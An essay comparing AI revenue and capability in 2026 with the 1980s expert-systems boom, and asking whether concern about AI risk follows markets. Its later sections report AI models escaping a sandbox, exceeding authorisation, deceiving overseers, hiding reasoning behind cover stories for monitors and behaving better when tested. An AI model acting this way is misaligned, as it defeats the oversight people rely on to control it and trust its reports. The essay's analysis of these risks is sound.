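Anthropic reported run-rate revenue of $81 billion as of the end of October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), the company calculates this by taking what customers paid for usage over the latest 28 days and for subscriptions over one month, then scaling both up to a year. For example, if usage brought in $4.6 billion and subscriptions $1.75 billion (an invented split), multiplying the first by about 13 and the second by 12 would give roughly $81 billion.

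Annualized revenue can be far above what a fast-growing company has earned over the year. Anthropic ended 2025 with annualized revenue of $9 billion, but its revenue for the whole year was nearly $4.6 billion, Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*. Both figures were accurate, since most of the year's sales came near its end.

OpenAI and Anthropic also count sales through cloud providers differently. In an example from Mills (2026), *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales.

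In September, news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached $70 billion. That figure was an attempt to apply Anthropic's method so that investors could compare the companies. OpenAI's usual method gave $50 billion. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* notes that investors treat annualized revenue as the clearest signal of demand. AI stocks fell when the lower figure came out (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*), although OpenAI's customers had not paid it any less.

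Anthropic's own figure for its annualized revenue rose by $10 billion in October to about $81 billion, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026), so it must have been about $71 billion at the end of September. That put Anthropic either 42 percent ahead of OpenAI or almost level with it, depending on the accounting. Harmon's and Ovum's estimates of the expert-systems market in the late 1980s differed by even more, perhaps also partly because they counted different things.

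Quarterly revenue is steadier, because it is money the companies recorded over three full months. These amounts, in billions of dollars, follow from the totals and growth rates in Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, and Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*:

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
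| First | 4.7 | 5.7 | 10.4 |
| Second | 11.6 | 6.7 | 18.3 |
| Third | 17.0 | 10.0 | 27.0 |

Combined revenue grew by about 75 percent in the second quarter and 48 percent in the third. Growth has slowed, but at 48 percent a quarter, revenue would still grow nearly fivefold in a year. Growth over shorter periods is too erratic to show much. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $65 billion at the end of July to $71 billion two months later, a rate that would multiply it by about 1.7 in a year. In October, it grew at a rate that would multiply it by nearly five in a year.

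### What the revenue costs

OpenAI spends more than $2 for every dollar it takes in. Dina reports that OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue. The loss had fallen from 150 percent of revenue to 109 percent, but it was still growing in dollars.

Anthropic is much closer to breaking even. In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million and an adjusted profit margin of 15 percent, which excludes costs such as paying employees in shares. Its net loss for the first half of the year was $80.7 billion, one of the largest ever recorded by any company. But Nolan explains that $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company did. Most of the loss therefore reflected the company's rising value rather than weak demand.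 Its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the same six months.

The larger risk is Anthropic's spending commitments, which EconoTimes reports total $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, with some payments extending to 2045. About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, equal to 87 percent of the annualized revenue Anthropic reported in October 2026. Some contracts require Anthropic to pay for a minimum amount of computing even if it uses less.

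Symbolics made the same kind of bet when it signed ten-year office leases in 1986, just before its sales fell. Anthropic is in a stronger position because it had $131 billion on hand before its share sale, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But its commitments are several times that sum, so the plan depends on sales continuing to grow.

### Money that goes round in a circle

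Many companies that supply AI laboratories also own parts of them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". Amazon, which sells computing power to Anthropic and resells its models, raised its valuation of its Anthropic stock by about $50.5 billion in one quarter, according to the company filing quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

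Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a laboratory. The laboratory spends the money on computing from a cloud company, and the cloud company spends it on chips from the chip maker. The cloud company and the chip maker have each recorded $10 billion of sales, though no outside customer has paid for anything. The chip maker has its cash back and owns part of the laboratory.

In this example the laboratory's own revenue is still zero. Such circular deals inflate the sales of chip makers and cloud companies, so those sales are poor evidence of demand for AI, let alone of its capability. The deals affect a laboratory's revenue only if its investors or suppliers also buy its models, which may happen to some extent. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but the buyers are mostly the marketplaces' customers, who want the models for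 their own work.

DARPA's part in the 1980s boom was more distorting, because its contracts supplied a large part of some vendors' income.

### Who counts as a user of AI?

Adoption surveys produce very different numbers because their questions and respondents differ. Stanford University's AI Index, as Senator cites it, reports that 78 percent of organisations were using AI in at least one function. That figure comes from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, whose respondents often work for large companies. A company of 50,000 people counts as an adopter even if only one marketing team uses a chatbot to draft emails.

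The US Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of American businesses, most of them small. In mid-2025 it asked whether they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, and about 9 percent said yes. By the end of the year about 18 percent said yes, partly because the bureau had widened the question to cover AI use in any business function.

Even a perfect survey of this kind would count users without recording what they use AI for. A bank that lets AI decide on loans and a bakery that uses it to write a menu would each count as one user. Adoption could also reach 100 percent and stay there while models continued to improve.

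The most quoted evidence against AI's usefulness is the claim that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots fail, which Senator also repeats. It comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT's NANDA project, which works on infrastructure for AI agents. The researchers reviewed about 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior managers at conferences. They reported that 60 percent of organisations had looked into a tool built for a particular business task, 20 percent had piloted one and 5 percent had put one into production with a measurable benefit.

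Critics have objected that these numbers don't support the headline. If 20 percent ran a pilot and 5 percent succeeded, one pilot in four worked. The sample was also small and informal, and many benefits take longer to measure than the roughly six months the researchers allowed. NANDA also had some interest in showing that existing tools were inadequate. The criticism is sound, although 25 percent is still a low success rate.

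Low success rates are weak evidence about how general a technology is. In INPUT's 1989 interviews, 43 percent of users' expert-system applications had reached production. Expert systems did better on that measure than language models because companies had chosen narrow problems that suited expert systems.

*The GenAI Divide* reports that nearly 40 percent of organisations had deployed general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, while only 5 percent had deployed tools built for a single task. In the 1980s, customers preferred specialised products. Senator writes that empty shells "turned out not to be a viable business" because customers wanted systems already filled with knowledge of their field. A chatbot comes with some knowledge of nearly every field. Drafting a letter is also easier than most of the jobs the single-task tools were built for, which explains part of the gap in deployment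 but probably not all of it.

### More code, fewer extra programs

AI companies have sold the most in software, and economists have begun to measure the results. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match either.

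At the top of that range, programmers produced 2.8 times as much coding activity but only 1.3 times as many releases, so each release took more than twice as much activity as before. Some of the extra work may have gone into quality or into unfinished projects. Some probably waited for people to review it, test it or decide what customers wanted. Those steps are weak links of the kind Charles Jones describes, and writing code faster does not speed them up.

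Laboratories charge business customers largely by the token, and coding agents use many tokens, so revenue follows activity more closely than finished software. A company can pay three times as much for AI and release 30 percent more programs. Its bill is a poor measure of what the AI has added, though the company may still be getting good value because programmers are expensive.

### Tests that don't depend on sales

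METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reported that the time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached up to 27 hours for public models by November 2026. It was doubling about every 3.6 months.

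Most of the tasks involve software, and a business can't leave a model unsupervised if it succeeds only half the time. In 1980 Digital's staff were unhappy with XCON when nearly one in four of its orders had suspected faults. A company that needs 99 percent reliability has to give a model much shorter tasks than the horizon suggests. But the trend is steep, and METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

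Developers can train models for benchmarks, but they can't train them on answers to problems that no one has solved. In the autumn of 2026 AI solved several of the best-known unsolved problems. On November 23 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP does not equal VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent, a quantity that is easy to define for any square table of numbers, and asks whether computing it for a large table takes an unmanageable number of additions and multiplications. The proofs establish that it does. Both come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

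OpenAI's models also proved that a central theory of the strong nuclear force is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, and an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. Douglas, Gross and colleagues assessed the first result in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) and complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it built on, though this does not undermine the result.

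These proofs are some of the strongest evidence of AI capability, but they have brought in almost no money. Few people will pay for a proof about permanents, and a lab earns nothing directly from a model it hasn't released.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well, since a program can check each attempt and the model can try again. Most office work has no such checker, so for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two of Anthropic's reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

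Epoch AI's test was small, with six models and one employer's tasks, and its standard was demanding. But its results fit the other evidence that AI is strongest where the answer can be checked and weaker where the job is to decide what is worth doing. Even on the latter kind of work, which an expert system could not have attempted, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

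### Does revenue rank companies as tests do?

OpenAI and Anthropic only loosely fit the idea that companies with higher revenue have better models. Their best public models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, although Anthropic's did better in the hand-graded test. Anthropic recorded 70 percent more revenue than OpenAI in the third quarter, but when both are measured by the same accounting method, their revenues were about equal in September.

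Revenue growth rates are a worse guide to progress. Epoch AI estimated from data to early 2026 that, after each company reached $1 billion in annualized revenue, Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. No capability test showed Anthropic's models improving three times as fast as OpenAI's. Anthropic had started from a smaller base and was taking customers from a larger rival, particularly among businesses and programmers. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* quotes an analyst who calls the coding tool Claude Code the biggest driver of Anthropic's growth.

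Epoch AI's analysis also shows how hard it is to read these trends as they happen. Epoch found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed to sevenfold a year from July 2025. A statistical comparison favoured that slowdown by 7 to 1, but growth then sped up sharply. Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in August 2026 if the main trend continued, or in December if growth followed the slower trend. Anthropic's quarterly revenue had already passed OpenAI's in the second quarter.

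Sales are an even poorer guide to model quality for other developers. Google's Gemini 4 Neon came third overall, behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, in tests that Artificial Analysis published in November as *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). But Google earns most of its money from advertising and puts AI into products that people already use, so nobody can judge the model's quality from the company's sales.

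According to You and Bye, each of the Chinese laboratories had annualized revenue below $1 billion in the latest figures, some of which date from late 2025. Anthropic's was about $1 billion at the start of 2025. Measured by revenue, the Chinese companies would be a year or more behind, but their best models trail the leaders by some months. They give many of those models away, as Olivetti did with its software for large customers in the 1980s.

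Changes in growth may be more informative than totals, because customers can switch providers. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to a "rough patch" in how its models compared with others in practice. OpenAI's growth rose from 18 percent to almost 50 percent in the same quarter. Dina, drawing on Bloomberg, attributes this to new models, AI agents and aggressive price cuts, so quality wasn't the only cause. At best, these changes show which company is ahead, and one company can pull ahead without the whole field advancing faster.

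### The five tests, applied to language models

A customer who wanted an expert system for a new subject had to pay someone to interview specialists, while a language model's customer can get help with contract law by describing the problem in a sentence. Companies still have to connect the model to their own data and check its work, which may be expensive. Part of the low cost could also be because the uses are easy, as they were at DuPont. METR's results make that explanation less likely for software, since the tasks models can complete have been getting longer and harder.

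Today's AI differs most clearly from 1980s expert systems in how many tasks it can do without being rebuilt. MYCIN needed a different set of rules before it could diagnose a car horn, while the same public model can now write software, analyze a data centre and draft a research report, though not always well.

AI revenue comes from a narrower range of uses than the models are capable of. Coding is the main source of Anthropic's recent growth, and its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion each on average. A company that resells models inside its own product could be serving millions of people in many fields or in a single profession, and the revenue totals would look the same. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's advertising business had reached $1 billion in annualized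 revenue by August. That revenue has even less to do with breadth, because advertisers pay for an audience.

**Upkeep per task.** When a lab releases a better model, many of its customers' uses improve at once, whereas XCON's yearly rule changes helped only Digital. But developers could find a gap in an expert system's rules and fill it. Correcting a single error inside a language model is harder, so customers mostly have to write better instructions and check whether the error returns.

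Evidence on whether customers renew after trials is thin. EconoTimes reports that more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and about 250 had each brought at least $10 million. Few companies spend that much on a trial. But the counts aren't broken down by industry or by how long each company has been a customer. Coding agents that became popular in late 2025 are also too new for a survey like Gill's, which went back to early expert systems after five years.

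AI revenue has risen together with direct measures of capability, namely time horizons and results on unsolved problems. In the 1980s, by contrast, sales of expert systems rose without any gain in the systems' breadth.

Language models do much better on these tests than expert systems did, though the case rests mostly on breadth and on the direct tests. The commercial figures add moderate support. Thousands of businesses with different problems are paying for the same few systems, so it's hard to believe that the models' abilities exist only in laboratories. The figures don't show how far those abilities extend beyond the tasks businesses now pay for.

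### Two comparisons with the 1980s

Senator, who worked on AI applications during the 1980s boom, compares it with the current one, which is far larger. He counted 264 papers with "large language model" or its abbreviation in the title at the main American AI conference of 2025, up from two in 2023. The first conference, in 1980, had eight papers on expert systems. Corporate investment in AI exceeded $252 billion in 2024, compared with about $1 billion in 1985. He also notes that manufacturers of specialized computers in the 1980s made them in small numbers and sold them mainly to research laboratories, while today's AI chips come from some of the richest companies in the world.

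He sees three ways in which a boom can end:

- **Disillusionment:** Inflated expectations fail, funding dries up, and researchers avoid the term "AI". This is what happened to expert systems.
- **Realism:** The boom deflates slowly as people learn what the technology can and cannot do, and it becomes one component among many.
- **Explosion:** The technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did.

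Senator hopes for realism and thinks it is by far the most likely. He wrote in 2025, after the release of GPT-5 made some people more sceptical about progress from larger models. The mathematical results and longer time horizons of 2026 make explosion more plausible than it looked then, and they are evidence against the idea that capability has levelled off.

His categories also combine financial success with economic impact, which can happen separately. Internet stocks crashed in 2000, but the internet still transformed the economy, so it went through something like disillusionment before explosion. An observer in 2001 who had to choose among the three endings would probably have chosen the wrong one.

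In his column *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (2025), subtitled "From engines of logic to engines of bullshit?", the historian Thomas Haigh focuses more on how little the two technologies share. Expert systems reasoned by explicit rules, to which a user could trace each conclusion, whereas language models produce likely text, whether or not it is true.

If expert systems and language models have little in common beyond the name "AI", the failure of expert systems is weak evidence that language models will fail. But Haigh's worry about truth is a version of the old complaint that expert systems were brittle. MYCIN would recommend the wrong treatment for cholera without any sign of doubt, and a language model can invent a source in the same way. The worry matters less where something outside the model checks its work. For example, the proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every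 step is valid, however the model came up with it.

### Is AI a bubble, and is it advancing?

A financial bubble exists when people pay more for assets than future profits will justify. Whether AI is in one depends partly on the technology, but also on competition, costs, interest rates and how patient investors are, so it is a separate question from whether the models are becoming more capable.

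Anthropic's first day on the stock market shows how little a share price has to do with what a company's models can do. The company raised a record $81.3 billion in November 2026 by selling shares at $83, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The shares opened at $111.50, which briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. They closed at just over $97, on a day when American share indexes reached seven-month lows, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. The fall from the opening price erased about a quarter of a trillion dollars of value within hours, with no change in the models' capabilities.

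At the closing price, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.7 trillion, or about 21 times its annualized revenue. Suppose its models become much better over the next few years and its revenue triples to about $240 billion, but competition holds its profit to 10 percent of sales, or $24 billion a year. If investors then pay 25 times annual profit, the company is worth $600 billion, and people who bought on the first day have lost nearly two-thirds of their money. These assumptions are invented but not extreme, and in this scenario a bubble bursts while capability is advancing quickly.

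There is serious evidence for a bubble. OpenAI's losses are growing in dollars, Anthropic has promised to spend many years' worth of its present revenue, and suppliers' sales depend partly on money they invested in their customers. But Anthropic's operations already generate cash, and combined revenue grew by almost half in one quarter, which is serious evidence against a bubble. The answer may differ by company, as it did in the 1980s, when Carnegie Group was becoming profitable while Symbolics was failing. Nobody can settle the question from 2026 accounts, because most of the profits that would justify today's prices are still years away.

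It is much clearer that models are quickly becoming more capable, and the evidence for this does not depend on whether AI companies make money. A proof checked by Lean, for example, would still be valid after a market crash. A crash could slow later progress, though, because AI labs need enormous sums for computing, which would be harder to raise if share prices fell.

Revenue could also keep rising for years after AI capability stops improving, as it did for expert systems, because customers would still be finding uses for the models they already had. You and Bye estimate that if benchmark scores and revenue both grow briskly for another year, AI will eventually be a trillion-dollar industry even if capability then stops improving in August 2027.

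## How does attention to AI risk move with booms and busts?

If AI companies' share prices fell, people might worry less about AI, because a failing industry is hard to see as a threat, but the companies' models would be no less dangerous. The 1980s boom and the AI winter after it are one test of whether concern about AI rises and falls with the market.

### What people feared in 1984

Mitch Waldrop, the Science journalist on the "Dark Ages" panel, had just attended the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's annual seminar in New York state, where people from many backgrounds spent several days trying to write a "human impact statement" for AI. In the transcript by McDermott and colleagues, Waldrop says the participants were enthusiastic, most of all about computers in schools, but he thought the public's fears were as strong as its hopes.

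Some people thought computers would erode their privacy and freedom, and asked who would write the programs that taught their children. Others expected to lose their jobs, which Waldrop called the "Frankenstein Anxiety". Others feared becoming a cog in a vast machine, with no real control over their lives. These were mostly fears of what governments and employers would do with computers. Waldrop did not mention anyone who was afraid that a machine would pursue goals of its own.

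He told the researchers that the fears had some basis, because governments could use large databases to harass people, and a program that understood language could monitor telephone calls. He wanted the field to take a position on such problems, as physicists did on arms control. But the seminar is weak evidence about AI in particular, because most people there did not distinguish AI from computers in general.

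Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) had more specific objections. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) traces the group to a mailing list that researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory started in 1981 out of fear of nuclear war. In 1984 three of CPSR's leaders criticised DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They raised the problem of brittleness in weapons, writing that AI systems, like all computer systems, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations", and argued against using them for decisions where a mistake could be devastating.

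*There Will Always Be Another Moonrise* raised a similar objection in Europe, where NATO and the Warsaw Pact had both installed missiles within eight minutes' flight of their targets. The short warning time increased the pressure to automate the decision to fire, and the essay criticised the assumption that expert systems could play a crucial part in that decision. Other critics doubted AI in general. Processed World's *Mind Games* called many expert systems "quite fallible" and quoted a claim that most AI programs did not work.

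*Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility* (1984), a note in John McCarthy's computer files, argued that professional responsibility went beyond warnings and included recognising how computers could improve society and helping to make that happen.

CPSR feared that people would trust AI with jobs it was too weak to do. That danger grows with sales, since each sale can put a brittle program in charge of something important. Anyone who shared CPSR's fear therefore had reason to watch adoption figures, although one missile system mattered more than a thousand tax programs. A machine too capable for people to control would be a different danger, because it could appear in a laboratory before anyone had sold a copy.

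### Machines beyond human control

The mathematician I. J. Good described this second danger in a 1965 article, long before the boom. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

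Muehlhauser tracked down Good's other forecasts. In 1962 Good guessed that machines would start improving themselves in this way in 1978. By 1970 he had pushed his date back about 16 years and expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

Good's final forecast range began in 1984, the year of the "Dark Ages" panel, yet there is little sign that people discussed his idea during the boom. Edward Fredkin came fairly close, but other leading researchers were talking about a century of work, and CPSR opposed DARPA's programme over unreliable machines. However, Muehlhauser was looking for dated forecasts, so he could easily have missed people who worried about the danger without putting a date on it.

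During the 1990s, superhuman AI was mainly a subject for futurists outside mainstream AI research. Many of them met on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat, where they discussed the "singularity", a point at which machine intelligence would transform the world faster than people could follow. This group supplied 18 of the 65 forecasts in the collection that Muehlhauser used, compared with five from the earliest AI scientists. The collection may exaggerate the group's importance, because Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was active on Extropy Chat, co-founded the institute that commissioned it.

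### Did the worry follow the market?

If concern about AI followed the market, it should have grown in the early 1980s and faded after 1987.

| Period | AI business | Attention to risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1959–1970 | Hardly any | Good publishes forecasts of machines that surpass people |
| 1981–1985 | Expert systems boom | CPSR forms and opposes AI in weapons; the public fears surveillance and job losses |
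| 1988–1989 | Leading vendors lose money | CPSR's membership peaks at 3,100 |
| 1991–1995 | Syntelligence closes and Symbolics goes bankrupt | CPSR shrinks to 2,100 members, then 1,800; futurists discuss superhuman AI |
| Late 2000s | References to AI in books are still declining | Hanson and Yudkowsky debate whether AI could arrive suddenly |
| August–November 2026 | Revenue grows quickly, but AI shares fall in November | OpenAI pauses some training; heads of AI companies call for slower development |

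CPSR lost about a third of its members in two years, but the AI bust does not seem to have been the cause. Membership peaked after the AI vendors got into trouble, and Finn and DuPont connect the decline with the end of the Cold War and CPSR's own problems with money and leadership. In 1990 the new Electronic Frontier Foundation gave CPSR $275,000 for work on civil liberties online, the largest donation in CPSR's history, and CPSR's newsletter turned to that subject.

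Jeff Johnson, a member of CPSR's board, argued in 1991 that people were wrong to assume world events had ended interest in the use of computers in critical systems, particularly military ones. He had a good point, since the weapons and their software still existed. Attention had moved away from the danger, but the AI market had little to do with it.

In 2026 concern about AI risk grew during a boom in revenue, but the immediate causes were incidents and tests. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training efforts in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. In September Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over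 safety concerns* (2026). Concern continued in November while AI shares were falling.

These dates don't support the idea that worry about AI simply follows the market, but they can't rule it out. One organisation's membership and an incomplete list of forecasts are a poor substitute for a count of what people wrote and said about AI risk each year. In 2026, sales, capability and concern rose together, which makes it hard to separate the effects of sales and capability on concern. A long fall in sales while models kept improving would be a much better test.

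### Does past hype make warnings less credible?

Good's record is a fair reason to discount later warnings. So is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists that Muehlhauser describes. About 59 percent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 50 years, or by 2022, and they were wrong. Robin Hanson said in a 2019 interview with AI Impacts that experts' dates also depended on the question. They expected it to take about twice as long for most people to lose their jobs to machines as for computers to be able to do almost everything. If experts can't give consistent dates, a warning that depends on one of those dates deserves less weight.

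But failed forecasts mainly discredit forecasts of the same kind. I. J. Good had no powerful machine to test, so he had to reason about what one might do. Someone warning about AI risk in 2026 can cite a model that escaped its sandbox, and a mistaken guess from 1962 is no reason to doubt that the escape happened.

Early AI researchers were also less uniformly optimistic than the history of hype suggests. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away and that its powers would soon be "incalculable". Minsky denied saying this, and the article contained many errors. About 42 percent of the scientists in the 1972 survey correctly expected human-level machine intelligence to take more than 50 years.

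People who discount a warning because of past false alarms should still give it some weight. Halving a 10 percent chance that the warning is right leaves a 5 percent chance, which is high enough to justify a lot of preparation if the warning is about a catastrophe.

Hanson also worried that if many people raised the alarm before AI was an acute problem, the public would learn to treat such concerns as scaremongering and take them less seriously when they mattered.

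A bust could make this worse. Suppose one campaigner warns that AI is about to take over and cites record sales, while another warns that AI systems fail in situations their designers did not foresee. When sales collapse, the first campaigner loses their main evidence. The second warning is as sound as before, but the public may confuse the two and dismiss both, just as the people at Asimov's seminar treated AI and computers as the same thing.

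Making warnings specific is a better answer to Hanson than staying silent until the danger is obvious, which would avoid false alarms but leave no time to prepare. If a warning describes the dangerous ability and the test that would reveal it, people can check it without looking at share prices, and one mistaken warning is less likely to discredit the rest.

### The case for waiting

Hanson's main argument in 2019 was that it was too early to put much effort into AI risk. He agreed that AI would deserve a fair amount of effort at some point, but he argued that people usually understand a problem better once it has taken shape, and that resources they save now can do more later. He compared early work on AI risk to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. He thought that useful preparation usually starts from concrete designs, and that it makes sense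 to build up a research field only shortly before people need it.

Hanson accepted an exception for AI that arrived suddenly, in one place, and was then beyond anyone's influence. People would have to prepare early because they could not know the date. If the average wait were 200 years and AI were equally likely to arrive in any year, the chance of it arriving next year would be half a percent, which Hanson granted might be high enough to act on. If progress came in many small steps and researchers were only halfway through them, the chance for next year would be far lower.

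Hanson expected AI to advance in small steps. He pointed out that the most-cited scientific papers receive only a small share of all citations, and that the best locomotives had improved fairly smoothly over time. He thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

Hanson's estimate now looks much too long, and gradual progress can still leave little time. METR's time horizon has risen fairly steadily, but at its recent pace it grows tenfold in a year. Preparation also takes time. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that researchers still have no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models. Anyone who took Hanson's estimate as a reason to put off the work in 2019 would now be seven years further behind.

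Hanson's argument is stronger for safeguards that depend on a concrete design. One way to supervise a modern AI model is to read the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and nobody could have tested that method before models did this. But this supports starting when a design exists, which can be long before it makes money. Backpropagation took ten years to get from a scientific journal to cheque-reading machines. If a safeguard for such a method took five years to develop, researchers who started when the article appeared would finish five years before the product came out, while those who waited for sales would finish five years after.

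### Models that nobody can buy

Sales figures leave out unreleased models, which may be the most capable ones. More than two dozen sources told Mills about debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI over models far more powerful than those on sale. In internal tests, these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Employees were discussing whether to keep future models internal, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

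The sources were anonymous, and a reputation for powerful secret models may help a company attract investors. But some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Nobody could have learned from Anthropic's sales figures that a model with this ability existed.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer example of lost sales. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026) reports that the company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. It was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

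OpenAI's head of safety said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and one of whether it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI cancelled the release, so customers never paid for the improvement.

Revenue can understate progress when a laboratory decides to hold back a model. Suppose a laboratory earns $10 billion a quarter and expects a new model to raise that to $14 billion. The model turns out to be very capable but deceptive, so the laboratory doesn't release it, and revenue stays at $10 billion. An analyst who looks only at the accounts would conclude that progress had stalled, even though capability jumped that quarter.

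A shortage of computing power can have a similar effect. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because its Astra model was using so much capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Demand was strong, but OpenAI could not turn all of it into sales.

The delay between capability and revenue may be short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, only weeks after the date it had planned for the cancelled model. An unreleased model can also earn money indirectly, for example by writing code for products that are on sale. Withholding a model from customers doesn't remove the danger, partly because employees may still give it important work. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

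### Tying attention to tests instead of sales

OpenAI already ties some of its precautions to what its models can do rather than to sales. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stronger monitoring and security. It cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and preliminary evidence that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model might reach the "critical" level for cyberattack skills in the company's safety rules.

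The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, each document would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used for aircraft and nuclear power stations. OpenAI called this an aspiration and acknowledged that safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as those in other industries.

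A wider policy could set out responses in advance, so that neither a boom nor a bust would decide them. The thresholds here are only examples:

| What the tests find | Response |
|---|---|
| No improvement on unfamiliar tasks for two years | Scale back emergency measures but continue long-term research |
| Models complete much longer tasks alone | Test more often, including during training |
| A model can break into well-defended computers | Isolate it and restrict which employees can use it |
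| A model hides its actions or exceeds its authority | Stop training it until researchers understand why |

Such a policy would have worked fairly well in the 1980s. Expert systems could do nothing outside their own subjects, so tests would have given no reason for emergency measures against superhuman machines, however fast sales grew. Tests on unusual cases would have supported CPSR's objection to AI in weapons. Neither conclusion would have changed when the vendors began losing money in 1988.

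It would be harder to apply now, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Mills reports that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a deceptive "cover story" for the people who monitor them. A failed test is therefore stronger evidence of danger than a passed test is of safety. Even XCON, which could not deceive anyone, did far better in its first test than in use. Accidents in real use should also count, and outsiders should check the results, since some employees fear that executives will put profit before safety.

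A company that pauses alone risks losing customers to rivals that haven't paused. Siddiqui reports that Altman discussed a voluntary pause with OpenAI's staff, possibly in coordination with rival laboratories, but that agreement might be difficult. A bust could slow training by making money scarce, but a company close to bankruptcy would also have more reason to release a model it has doubts about and less money for safety research. Governments or foundations could protect that research by funding it at a level that does not depend on AI sales.

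### What each mistake would cost

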